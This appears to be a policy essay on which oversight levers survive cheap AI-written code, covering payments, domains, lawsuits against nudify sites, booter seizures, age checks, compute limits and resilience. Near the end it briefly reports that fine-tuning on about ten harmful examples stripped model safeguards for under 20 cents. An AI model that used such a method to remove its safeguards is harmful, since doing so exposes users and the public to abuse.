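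The largest personhood check so far is World, which scans people's irises with a special device. About 350,000 people in Kenya had signed up by August 2023, when the government suspended World over privacy concerns. In May 2025 a Kenyan court ordered the company to delete the data. An AI agent could rewrite World's app, but the new version would have no enrolled users, and no websites would accept it. There is little evidence yet on whether personhood checks reduce misuse of AI, and they would not prevent harm that one person can cause from one account.

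### Suing the operators

San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 nudify websites in August 2024. His office did not know at the time who owned many of the sites, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024). Fortune (2024) reported that the sites were based in Estonia, Serbia, Britain and elsewhere.

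The suit went best against defendants the city could find. The company Briver agreed in 2025 to pay $100,000 and stop running such sites (San Francisco City Attorney's Office, 2025). A developer who had first claimed free-speech protection (Particle.news, *San Francisco Wins Settlement in AI Deepfake Porn Lawsuit*) later settled too. By February 2026, Chiu expected default judgments, which courts give when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three more companies. The city was still trying to deliver the papers to another defendant. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, reports that 11 of the original sites had shut down, at least in California.

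Suppliers contributed to this success. The city attorney's office acknowledges that some registrars and domain registries helped it take sites down. A lawsuit gives these companies a good reason to act, since they can cite a public complaint instead of deciding alone that a customer is breaking the law.

At a pace of eleven sites in 18 months, closing the 181 sites that ISD found would take about 25 years, even if nobody opened another. But there are fewer operators than sites. Among 28 sites that ISD examined closely, it found at least 12 groups of domains with signs of a common owner, so a suit that identifies one owner could close several sites.

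Finding a site's owner is often the hardest part. Registration records hid the owner of 80 percent of the domains. ISD identified 14 companies, none of which was registered solely in a country with transparent ownership records. One of the busiest sites had company registrations in England and Belize, and its terms of service specified Estonian law.

Investigators can also examine a site's finances. One site claims to have paid $2.6 million in commissions to people who sent it customers, at rates of up to 40 percent. If that is true, those customers spent at least $6.5 million. An order to close such a business would affect it far more than a $100,000 penalty, which would be small compared with its revenue.

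xAI, which makes Grok, can't hide in this way. When people used Grok to undress women on X, the company limited image editing to paying users on 9 January 2026 and added further safeguards five days later. ISD counted more than 33,000 posts asking Grok for such edits in February and more than 15,000 in March, but Grok appeared to have stopped complying. Regulators and public anger produced that change before any court had ruled. Women depicted in the images have since brought a proposed class action, and a federal judge in California refused to pause it or move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*.

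Advertising platforms can also sue. In June 2025 Meta sued Joy Timeline HK, the Hong Kong company behind the CrushAI nudify apps, to stop it from advertising on Facebook and Instagram. No judgment appears to be public. Other advertisers continued, and Indicator found at least 9,156 ads for 11 nudify tools on Meta's platforms between 10 September and late 2025. Meta could sue an advertiser it had identified, but reviewing ads before they run would have done more to stop the others.

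Criminal law can reach people who use these tools when their victims know them. A Spanish juvenile court sentenced 15 schoolchildren to a year of probation for making nude images of classmates. The tool they used was still online when Fortune reported the sentence.

Making software cheaper to build doesn't change who is legally responsible for a service, but it can make lawsuits less useful. When one person with an AI agent can build a site in a day, a city may win against someone with no money and find a similar site the next week. If people build the tool for themselves, there is no operator to sue. Closing every site also wouldn't remove the open-source models behind them, which "continue to circulate online", according to San Francisco's complaint, quoted by KQED.

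### Lawful speech and the right to appeal

Unlike a court ordering a site to close, a payment company can act without hearing both sides or giving reasons. itch.io hid its adult games without notifying developers or first checking which games broke a rule. Many lawful games became hard to find, along with the few that had prompted the campaign. More than 200,000 people signed a petition against the companies.

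Pressure from payment processors has continued. In September 2026 the Japanese site pixivFANBOX, where fans pay artists, suspended sexual and violent fiction, including some posts that were years old, and openly cited payment processors' concerns (Amber V, 2026, *Japanese artists on pixivFANBOX face suspensions of sexual and violent fiction*). 404 Media's *Credit Card Companies Are Hurting the Future of Video Games* distinguishes such restrictions from those on Civitai, where people used some of the models to make sexual images of real people without consent. A control that is reasonable for Civitai can be far too broad for fiction.

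Defenders of these controls can reply that courts and regulators are able to supervise them. Visa and Mastercard cut off donations to WikiLeaks in 2010. *Petition for Government Oversight of Payment Network Censorship* puts the drop in WikiLeaks' funding at 95 percent, a figure that came from WikiLeaks. Iceland's Supreme Court later ordered Visa's local partner to resume the donations. In 2015 a US appeals court stopped an Illinois sheriff from pressing card companies to abandon Backpage, a classified advertising site, because an official may not use threats to suppress speech that he has no power to ban. In August 2025 President Trump told bank regulators to act against firms that refuse customers because of their beliefs or lawful business.

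Courts are a slow remedy, though. The Icelandic ruling came more than two years after the cut-off, and itch.io could not have gone without PayPal for that long. The US decision also covers only pressure from officials, so it does not apply to pressure from Collective Shout, which is a private group.

Regulators may add to processors' caution. The FTC (2026), the US consumer protection agency, cites its earlier cases against Paddle and against a processor that served a business-coaching scheme. Such cases protect people from fraud, but processors also learn from them that serving the wrong merchant can lead to enforcement action, while refusing a lawful one usually costs them only the fees.

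Notice, written reasons and a quick independent appeal would fix much of this without removing the control. The EU's Digital Services Act already requires hosting services to give users reasons when they remove material or stop payments for it, but it doesn't require the same of the payment company that asked them to. San Francisco's suit was before a judge from the start, but legal experts still warned that it may prompt wider First Amendment challenges, according to the Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025).

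### Ranking the four controls

The table ranks the controls by how hard it is to find a substitute once the code is free.

| Rank | Control | What a substitute needs besides code | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Recognised identity | Acceptance by browser makers, phone makers or websites | Strong cases for certificates, little on personhood |
| 2 | Card payments | A bank and processor under the same network rules, or customers who will pay another way | Civitai's figures, which it published itself |
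| 3 | Operator liability | An operator whom courts can't identify or reach | Mainly one city's lawsuit |
| 4 | Domains and hosting | Another registrar and host, and a way to tell visitors | Good counts of suppliers, few of what happens after they refuse |

The order of these controls can change with the target. Identity checks come first only where a few companies decide whom to recognise, as with browsers and phones. The free certificates that nudify sites use would rank last. Liability may be the hardest to escape for a known company with offices and money in the country, such as xAI, because it can't become anonymous. Losing card payments matters a great deal to a business but has no effect on a group that shares files for free.

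The evidence on payments is weaker than it looks from the number of cases. ISD found Visa branding on 19 nudify sites and Mastercard branding on 14, but did not check whether the sites could take cards. In its closer study, card payments went through cryptocurrency companies, so sites may display the logos only to reassure customers. At least four of the 28 sites accepted Telegram Stars, a currency that people can buy through Apple's and Google's stores, so those two companies also have some influence over the payments.

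For domains and hosting, the most useful missing evidence is a count of visitors before and after several suppliers drop the same group of sites. San Francisco's closures come closest to providing it. Traffic to leading sites rose 4 percent, but this doesn't show that the closures failed, since traffic might have grown faster without them.

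## Deciding whether to keep, strengthen or replace a lever

An overseer who has to decide about a lever can ask five questions, in this order:

1. Whom must it stop: casual users, businesses or determined groups?
2. What share of them does it stop now?
3. What is its code share?
4. How fast is that part getting cheaper?
5. What does the overseer see through the lever that would be lost without it?

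This order saves work because a lever's code share hardly matters if the lever doesn't stop the people it was meant to stop. The main reason to keep it is then what the overseer learns from it.

### Whom the lever must stop

Casual users give up when the easy route closes. Businesses have customers, bank accounts and a reputation to protect, so they mostly obey rules they could evade. Determined groups will spend weeks on a workaround and find skilled people to help. Ansari rated his twenty controls separately against operators of low, medium and high capability. Of the 60 ratings, only 11 were "adequate", and nine of those were against the least capable operators.

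Guesses about who the users are can be badly wrong. Booters are websites that rent out cyberattacks, letting a customer flood somebody's website or home connection with traffic until it stops working, for a few dollars a month. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied booter customers after police seized dozens of the sites and redirected their addresses to a page that logged every visit. Only about 2 percent of visits came through a service that hides the visitor's address, and none came through the anonymity network Tor, although one might expect such customers to know how to hide. Three quarters of the visitors went to only one of the seized sites, and most behaved like casual users.

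### What share it stops now

In December 2022, the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to the largest booters, which are websites that sell denial-of-service attacks. More than half of the sites came back, after a median of one day. Their operators could restart almost at once, so the seizure is a good guide to what a takedown can achieve when code costs nothing. The new addresses attracted 80 to 90 percent fewer visits than the old ones, but two major booters survived and smaller ones sprang up. Attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 percent, for at most about six weeks. Police seized 13 more domains in May 2023. All of those booters returned, and attacks hardly changed.

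The first seizure looks like a failure if you count returning sites and a success if you count visits. The police wanted fewer attacks, so the number of attacks is the best measure. Even that count may overstate the seizure's effect, because attacks often decline around Christmas anyway.

Age checks on pornography sites give an unusually precise measure of where blocked activity goes. Since 2023, 25 US states have required these sites to verify that visitors are adults. Pornhub, the largest, blocked users in nearly all of those states, while XVideos and XNXX ignored the laws. Brown, Davis and Pope (2026), in *Can Online Activity Be Regulated?*, used browsing records from a panel of about 550,000 people to track what users did next. Of every 100 hours people had spent on the top 25 sites, about 50 were on sites that never restricted access. Another 30 continued through VPNs, which make a user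 appear to be somewhere else. Ten moved to sites that ignored the law, and ten ended. The block stopped about a fifth of the activity it applied to and a tenth of the total.

Searches for the main compliant site fell by 51 percent, according to *Age Verification and Public Adaptation*, so anyone who looked only at that site would have greatly overestimated the effect. The data on hours also cover only adults, whom the laws were not meant to stop. Brown and colleagues think young adults are a useful guide to how teenagers respond, but they had no comparable data on minors.

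### Code share, speed and visibility

Code is such a small part of card payments or app signing that an overseer can ignore how fast code is getting cheaper. That rate matters most for a small tool that is useful even if nobody else uses it.

Some levers with a small code share, such as a legal limit on training computation, weaken because something other than code gets cheaper. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls by a factor of 3 to 60 each year. To keep that ability out of reach, a government would have to cut the limit to between a third and a sixtieth of its level within a year. That range is too wide for planning the cuts in advance, so the government would have to keep measuring how fast the required computation falls.

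Falling costs can also change which policy works. In a model by Qian and colleagues, promoting price competition among firms that adapt AI models helps consumers only while computing or data preparation is expensive, and subsidizing computing helps them only once those costs are low. The model covers consumer welfare, not takedowns, but it gives a good reason to review any rule when costs reach a set level as well as on a set date.

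A lever that blocks almost nobody can still be worth keeping for the information it gives overseers. A model hub that fails to stop a file from circulating still has download counts and a record of which models people built from it. Before giving up such a lever, an overseer should check whether anyone else holds the same records.

### A rating for each lever

The ratings in this table are judgements, because few studies have measured how many people a lever stopped. "Short" means the lever may lose most of its effect within a year, "medium" means one to three years, and "long" means more than three years if the law doesn't change.

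| Lever | Casual users | Businesses | Determined groups | Expected life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing a program from a code host | Medium | Strong | Weak | Short for small programs, medium for large ones |
| Withdrawing a harmful package release | Strong | Strong | Medium | Long |
| Deleting a model from a hub | Medium | Strong | Weak | Short once copies exist |
| Shutting down a hub's browser tools | Strong | Medium | Weak | Medium |
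| Removing one app from a store | Medium | Medium | Weak | Short, longer if the app needs many users |
| App signing and developer registration | Strong | Strong | Medium | Long |
| Withholding preinstalled phone services | Strong | Strong | Weak | Long |
| Closing a rented-computing account | Little use | Strong | Medium | Medium |
| Restricting a hosted model | Strong | Strong | Medium | Months for each new capability |
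| Export controls on chips | Little use | Strong | Medium | Long for large training runs, short for a fixed task |
| Export controls on chip-design software | Little use | Strong | Medium | Medium |
| Checks built into chips | Little use | Untested | Untested | Long if they resist tampering |
| Cutting off card payments | Strong | Strong | Weak | Long |
| Withdrawing domains and hosting | Medium | Medium | Weak | Medium |
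| Refusing to recognise a certificate or identity | Strong | Strong | Medium | Long |
| Suing the operator | Weak | Strong | Weak | Long |

No lever rates as strong against determined groups. Withdrawing a package release works better than deleting a model because an attacker who spreads malicious code through a registry has to reach the registry's users, while someone who wants a model needs only a copy. The chip checks are untested because the mechanisms that international proposals depend on "do not yet exist at governance grade", as *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) concludes.

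### Three levers together

Overseers rarely rely on one lever, so it matters how several combine. In this illustrative case, 10,000 people seek a prohibited tool. They have to get an app, pay for it, and have a hosted AI model carry out their request. App-store removals let 40 percent of them through, a payment ban lets 50 percent through, and the model's filter lets 30 percent through. If the three act independently, the number who get the tool is

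10,000 × 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 600

Coding agents then make the app easy to build, so app-store removals let 80 percent through and 1,200 people get the tool, twice as many as before.

Treating the levers as independent is optimistic, since a person who can get past one probably has the skill or patience to get past others. At the opposite extreme, the same determined people get past all three, so everyone who gets past the model's filter also gets past the payment ban and the removals, and 3,000 people get the tool. Weakening the removals doesn't change that number, because the filter was already the tightest of the three.

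A mixture is more likely than either extreme. Suppose 2,000 determined people get past every lever and the levers act independently on the other 8,000, while the overall percentages stay the same as before.

| Who gets through | Before cheap code | After |
|---|---|---|
| The levers act independently | 600 | 1,200 |
| 2,000 pass everything, the rest independently | about 2,090 | about 2,280 |
| The same people pass every lever | 3,000 | 3,000 |

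Losing a weak lever matters only when it catches people the others miss. In the independent case, 1,500 people would have passed both the payment ban and the filter, and the app-store removals stopped 900 of them. In the fully overlapping case, 3,000 people would have passed both, and the removals stopped none of them. An overseer can check for this difference by sampling people who got past the other levers and counting how many the weak one stopped.

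Counting people can also mislead if a few of them do most of the harm. In the mixed case, nearly everyone who gets through is determined, before and after. If those 2,000 people are the dangerous ones, the three levers together are failing, and repairing the app-store removals would barely help.

### Choosing a response

A faster lever helps when the harm takes time to build up, as with an app that has to stay in a store for weeks to earn back its cost. It helps less when a replacement takes a day. Police acted against the booters again less than five months after the first seizure, which had followed a four-year gap, but still had little effect on the number of attacks. Vu and colleagues found that the repeated action made users feel less safe and drove some operators out of the market, so persistence may be worth more than its effect on attack numbers.

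An overseer can also move control to something that doesn't depend on code, such as payments. In 2017 PayPal closed accounts linked to booters, and the booters' revenue dropped sharply. They then switched to cryptocurrency, which kept them in business but made it harder for casual customers, who were most of their market, to pay.

Levers work best together when each reaches people the others don't. *The Open-Weight Paradox* compares five threats from open-weight models with four kinds of control, based on hardware, software, institutions and legal liability. No single kind covers all five threats. Liability, for example, gives companies a reason to be careful but does little about people who misuse a model without a commercial aim. Adding a second lever aimed at companies would leave the same gap.

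Some levers do more good when they warn or watch people instead of blocking them. Britain's National Crime Agency set up fake booters, sites that pretended to sell denial-of-service attacks, and showed warnings to people who registered. The sites had about 7,000 visits in two months. In an earlier campaign, the agency spent only a few thousand pounds on search adverts telling people who looked for booters that the attacks were illegal. Attacks on British targets stopped growing for six months while attacks elsewhere kept rising, but the effect ended soon after the adverts did. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results, so the British success may not be typical, though the campaign's effect lasted longer than that of seizing booter sites. Fake services raise concerns about entrapment, and any move from blocking to watching needs limits on what the overseer may record.

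The remaining response is to accept that people will get the tool and focus on defence and recovery instead. The main disagreement in AI policy about levers of this kind is how often governments should choose this response.

### The case for tighter control

Advocates of tighter control argue that governments can't get some levers back once they lose them. Barnett, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI development. He rates four as reversible, including states refusing inspections, and five as almost impossible to reverse, including the release of a catastrophically dangerous model. Training such a model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it could take only a handful. Nobody knows how to prove to a rival government that every copy has been deleted. Barnett therefore wants governments to act before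 anyone trains such a model, and to begin early because there will be no clear warning of the "points of no return".

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a ban on new training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a tenth of the level at which the EU presumes systemic risk. Inspectors would monitor runs between 10²² and 10²⁴. The proposal also restricts research into better algorithms, which would otherwise soon make the limit ineffective. Like other forms of compute governance, it depends on advanced training needing a large number of chips.

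The argument from irreversibility is strong, and it gives a useful rule that the harder a lever would be to restore, the less evidence of danger an overseer should wait for. But a ban of this kind would need chip monitoring that doesn't exist yet, inspections that governments may refuse, and limits on research that are harder to verify than limits on chips. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a milder approach, in which developers rigorously assess each model's risks before deciding how openly to release it. This would suit a wide range of models, but it depends on assessors recognising dangerous abilities before release.

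### The case for resilience

Resilience is the capacity to withstand harm and recover from it. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call it the most neglected defence against AI risks and argue that it "must become central". They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to stay widely available. A plan that works only if dangerous models stay scarce would then fail, so they want a broad set of defences.

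Kapoor and Narayanan argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* that AI has no bottleneck like the one that let inspectors limit the spread of nuclear weapons. A bomb needs enriched uranium, which is hard to get, but adversaries, they say, can match the best AI models within months. To keep those capabilities from spreading, a government would have to license releases and restrict open-weight models, and then keep extending its powers as models improved. A single breakthrough in cheap training could make these controls useless, and the damage would be worse in a country that had prepared no other defence.

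Kapoor and Narayanan's main example is software security. Programs that find flaws automatically have outperformed people for years, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems, and software became safer. They acknowledge that the change was painful and that teenagers were able to take major websites offline. They now want AI-assisted testing for schools, hospitals and power grids, and rewards for people who report flaws. Against biological attacks, they propose screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials, which would help whether or not the attacker used AI.

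Others have reached similar conclusions. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) argued early on for helping society adapt as well as controlling what models can do. The Institute for Progress's *Preparing for Launch* criticises AI safety researchers for neglecting defences that would still work after capabilities spread. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, expects that damaging incidents may become a persistent problem, and would judge a country's success with AI by the benefits left after subtracting the costs of those incidents.

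Chips are a physical bottleneck for training the largest models but not for running a finished one, so the comparison with uranium is too simple. The case for resilience is therefore most convincing for capabilities that open-weight models already have or will have within months. It is weaker where defenders have nothing to repair, or where a single successful attack would be catastrophic.

The two camps also disagree less than they seem to. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare, and that restricting access might help in the short run. A government that restricts a model should therefore pay for repairs at the same time. Kapoor and Narayanan suspect that governments neglect this because resilience requires many agencies, companies and local bodies to act, while the executive branch can restrict one company with a single order.

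### When erosion is welcome

Some levers should be allowed to weaken. Boulos argues that platforms, app stores and card companies have become a kind of private government that people can't vote out and often can't appeal to. He expects most people to be able to generate their own software within a few years, which would let them filter a social media feed as they like or compare air fares without the airline's algorithm working against them. But platforms can refuse to connect to such software, as Salesforce did by changing its terms to stop other companies' AI tools from using data in Slack, its messaging service. Boulos wants a legal right of access to one's own data and to the systems that people depend on. The ACCESS Act, a bill before the US Congress, would go part of the way by requiring large platforms to provide interfaces that outside agents can use to examine and possibly remove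 personal data.

The benefit is larger for countries that own little of the infrastructure. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a finding that only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and only 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs. In other countries, an open-weight model may be the only capable AI that a foreign company or government can't switch off. Such cutoffs are a practical concern because Nayara Energy has already lost its email to European sanctions, and foreign users have lost Fable 5 to an American order.

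Erosion also helps people one may not want to help. When OpenAI released two open-weight models in August 2025, it said they would "help expand democratic AI rails". *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) points out that the US government can run these models on classified systems with no usage policy to negotiate. This frees a powerful state from a private gatekeeper's rules, which were one of the few outside limits on what it did with the model.

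A reasonable test is whether the lever had a law behind it, a stated reason and a quick appeal. If it had none of these, as when itch.io hid thousands of lawful games under pressure from payment companies, losing it may do more good than harm, even if a few harmful products return. If a lever protects identifiable victims, such as people depicted in sexual deepfakes, adding an appeal makes more sense than welcoming its loss.

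### How these decisions fail

A restriction can push activity out of sight instead of stopping it. *The Open-Weight Paradox* cites a 2025 Gartner survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders, in which 69 percent suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. If an employer bans a tool without offering an approved one, employees may keep using it without the employer knowing. Chip export controls have the same problem. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips in about seven months, using false paperwork about where they were going. These figures don't measure how much use the rules prevented, but they show why a fall in recorded activity is weak evidence of success. An approved alternative, such as subsidised computing with monitoring, would keep more users where an overseer can see them.

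A rule can also burden only the companies that obey it. After the age-check laws, searches for the leading non-compliant site rose by 48.1 percent. If this continues, the companies most willing to follow rules will have the fewest users, and each new rule will cover less of the market. Before imposing a duty on a service, a government should check what action it can take against rivals that refuse to comply, especially foreign ones.

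Concentration is harder to notice because it makes oversight easier at first. Barnett recommends selling fewer AI chips directly to small buyers and steering those buyers towards cloud services, which would keep the chips in a few large data centres that governments can track. This would also give the cloud companies more power over everybody else, including the power that Boulos objects to. A government that does this should give customers a right to reasons and appeals from the start, since it will have less leverage over the companies later.

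Finally, an overseer may restrict one route while leaving an easier one open. Researchers showed in 2024 that further training on as few as ten harmful examples could weaken a model's safeguards, at a cost of less than 20 cents. The method worked through OpenAI's paid service as well as on an open-weight model, so a ban on downloads alone would not have stopped people from using it through the paid service. Both models are now old, but it is still worth checking whether any new rule leaves an easier route open.

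### When to review a lever

An overseer should decide in advance which signs would show that a lever is failing, because the people who run it can otherwise pick a number that makes it look successful. The thresholds below are suggested starting points and are not based on measurements of when levers fail.

| Indicator | Review the lever when |
|---|---|
| Time until a working equivalent appears | Half of all removals have one within a week |
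| Audience that the equivalent regains | It reaches a quarter of the original's within a month |
| People whom only this lever stops | They are under 5 percent of those who pass the others |
| Cost of a tested replacement with a year's upkeep | It has halved since the last review |
| Lag of open-weight models on the dangerous task | It is shorter than the time defenders need |
| Share of the activity that the overseer can see | It falls by a fifth in three months and the harm doesn't |
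| Services that ignore the rule | They carry more than a third of the activity |
| Contested removals reversed on appeal | They exceed one in twenty |

The booter seizures would have triggered a review within days because so many sites came back. They would still have passed the test on audience, which suggests keeping the lever and looking for a better way to use it. The age-check laws would have failed the test on services that ignore the rule even before the laws took effect, since users already spent half of their time on such sites.

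These thresholds should be stricter for levers that would be nearly impossible to restore. For example, an overseer who has to act before the danger is certain might begin a review when the lag of open-weight models falls to twice the time that defenders need.

The decision should also depend on the state of the defences. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) offers a way to assess a country's vulnerability and resilience to advanced AI, which laboratory tests of a model can't show. If a restriction on a hacking model is about to fail, overseers should track the share of hospitals and small firms that have installed the security patches. While that share is low, even a partly effective restriction may be worth keeping for another few months.
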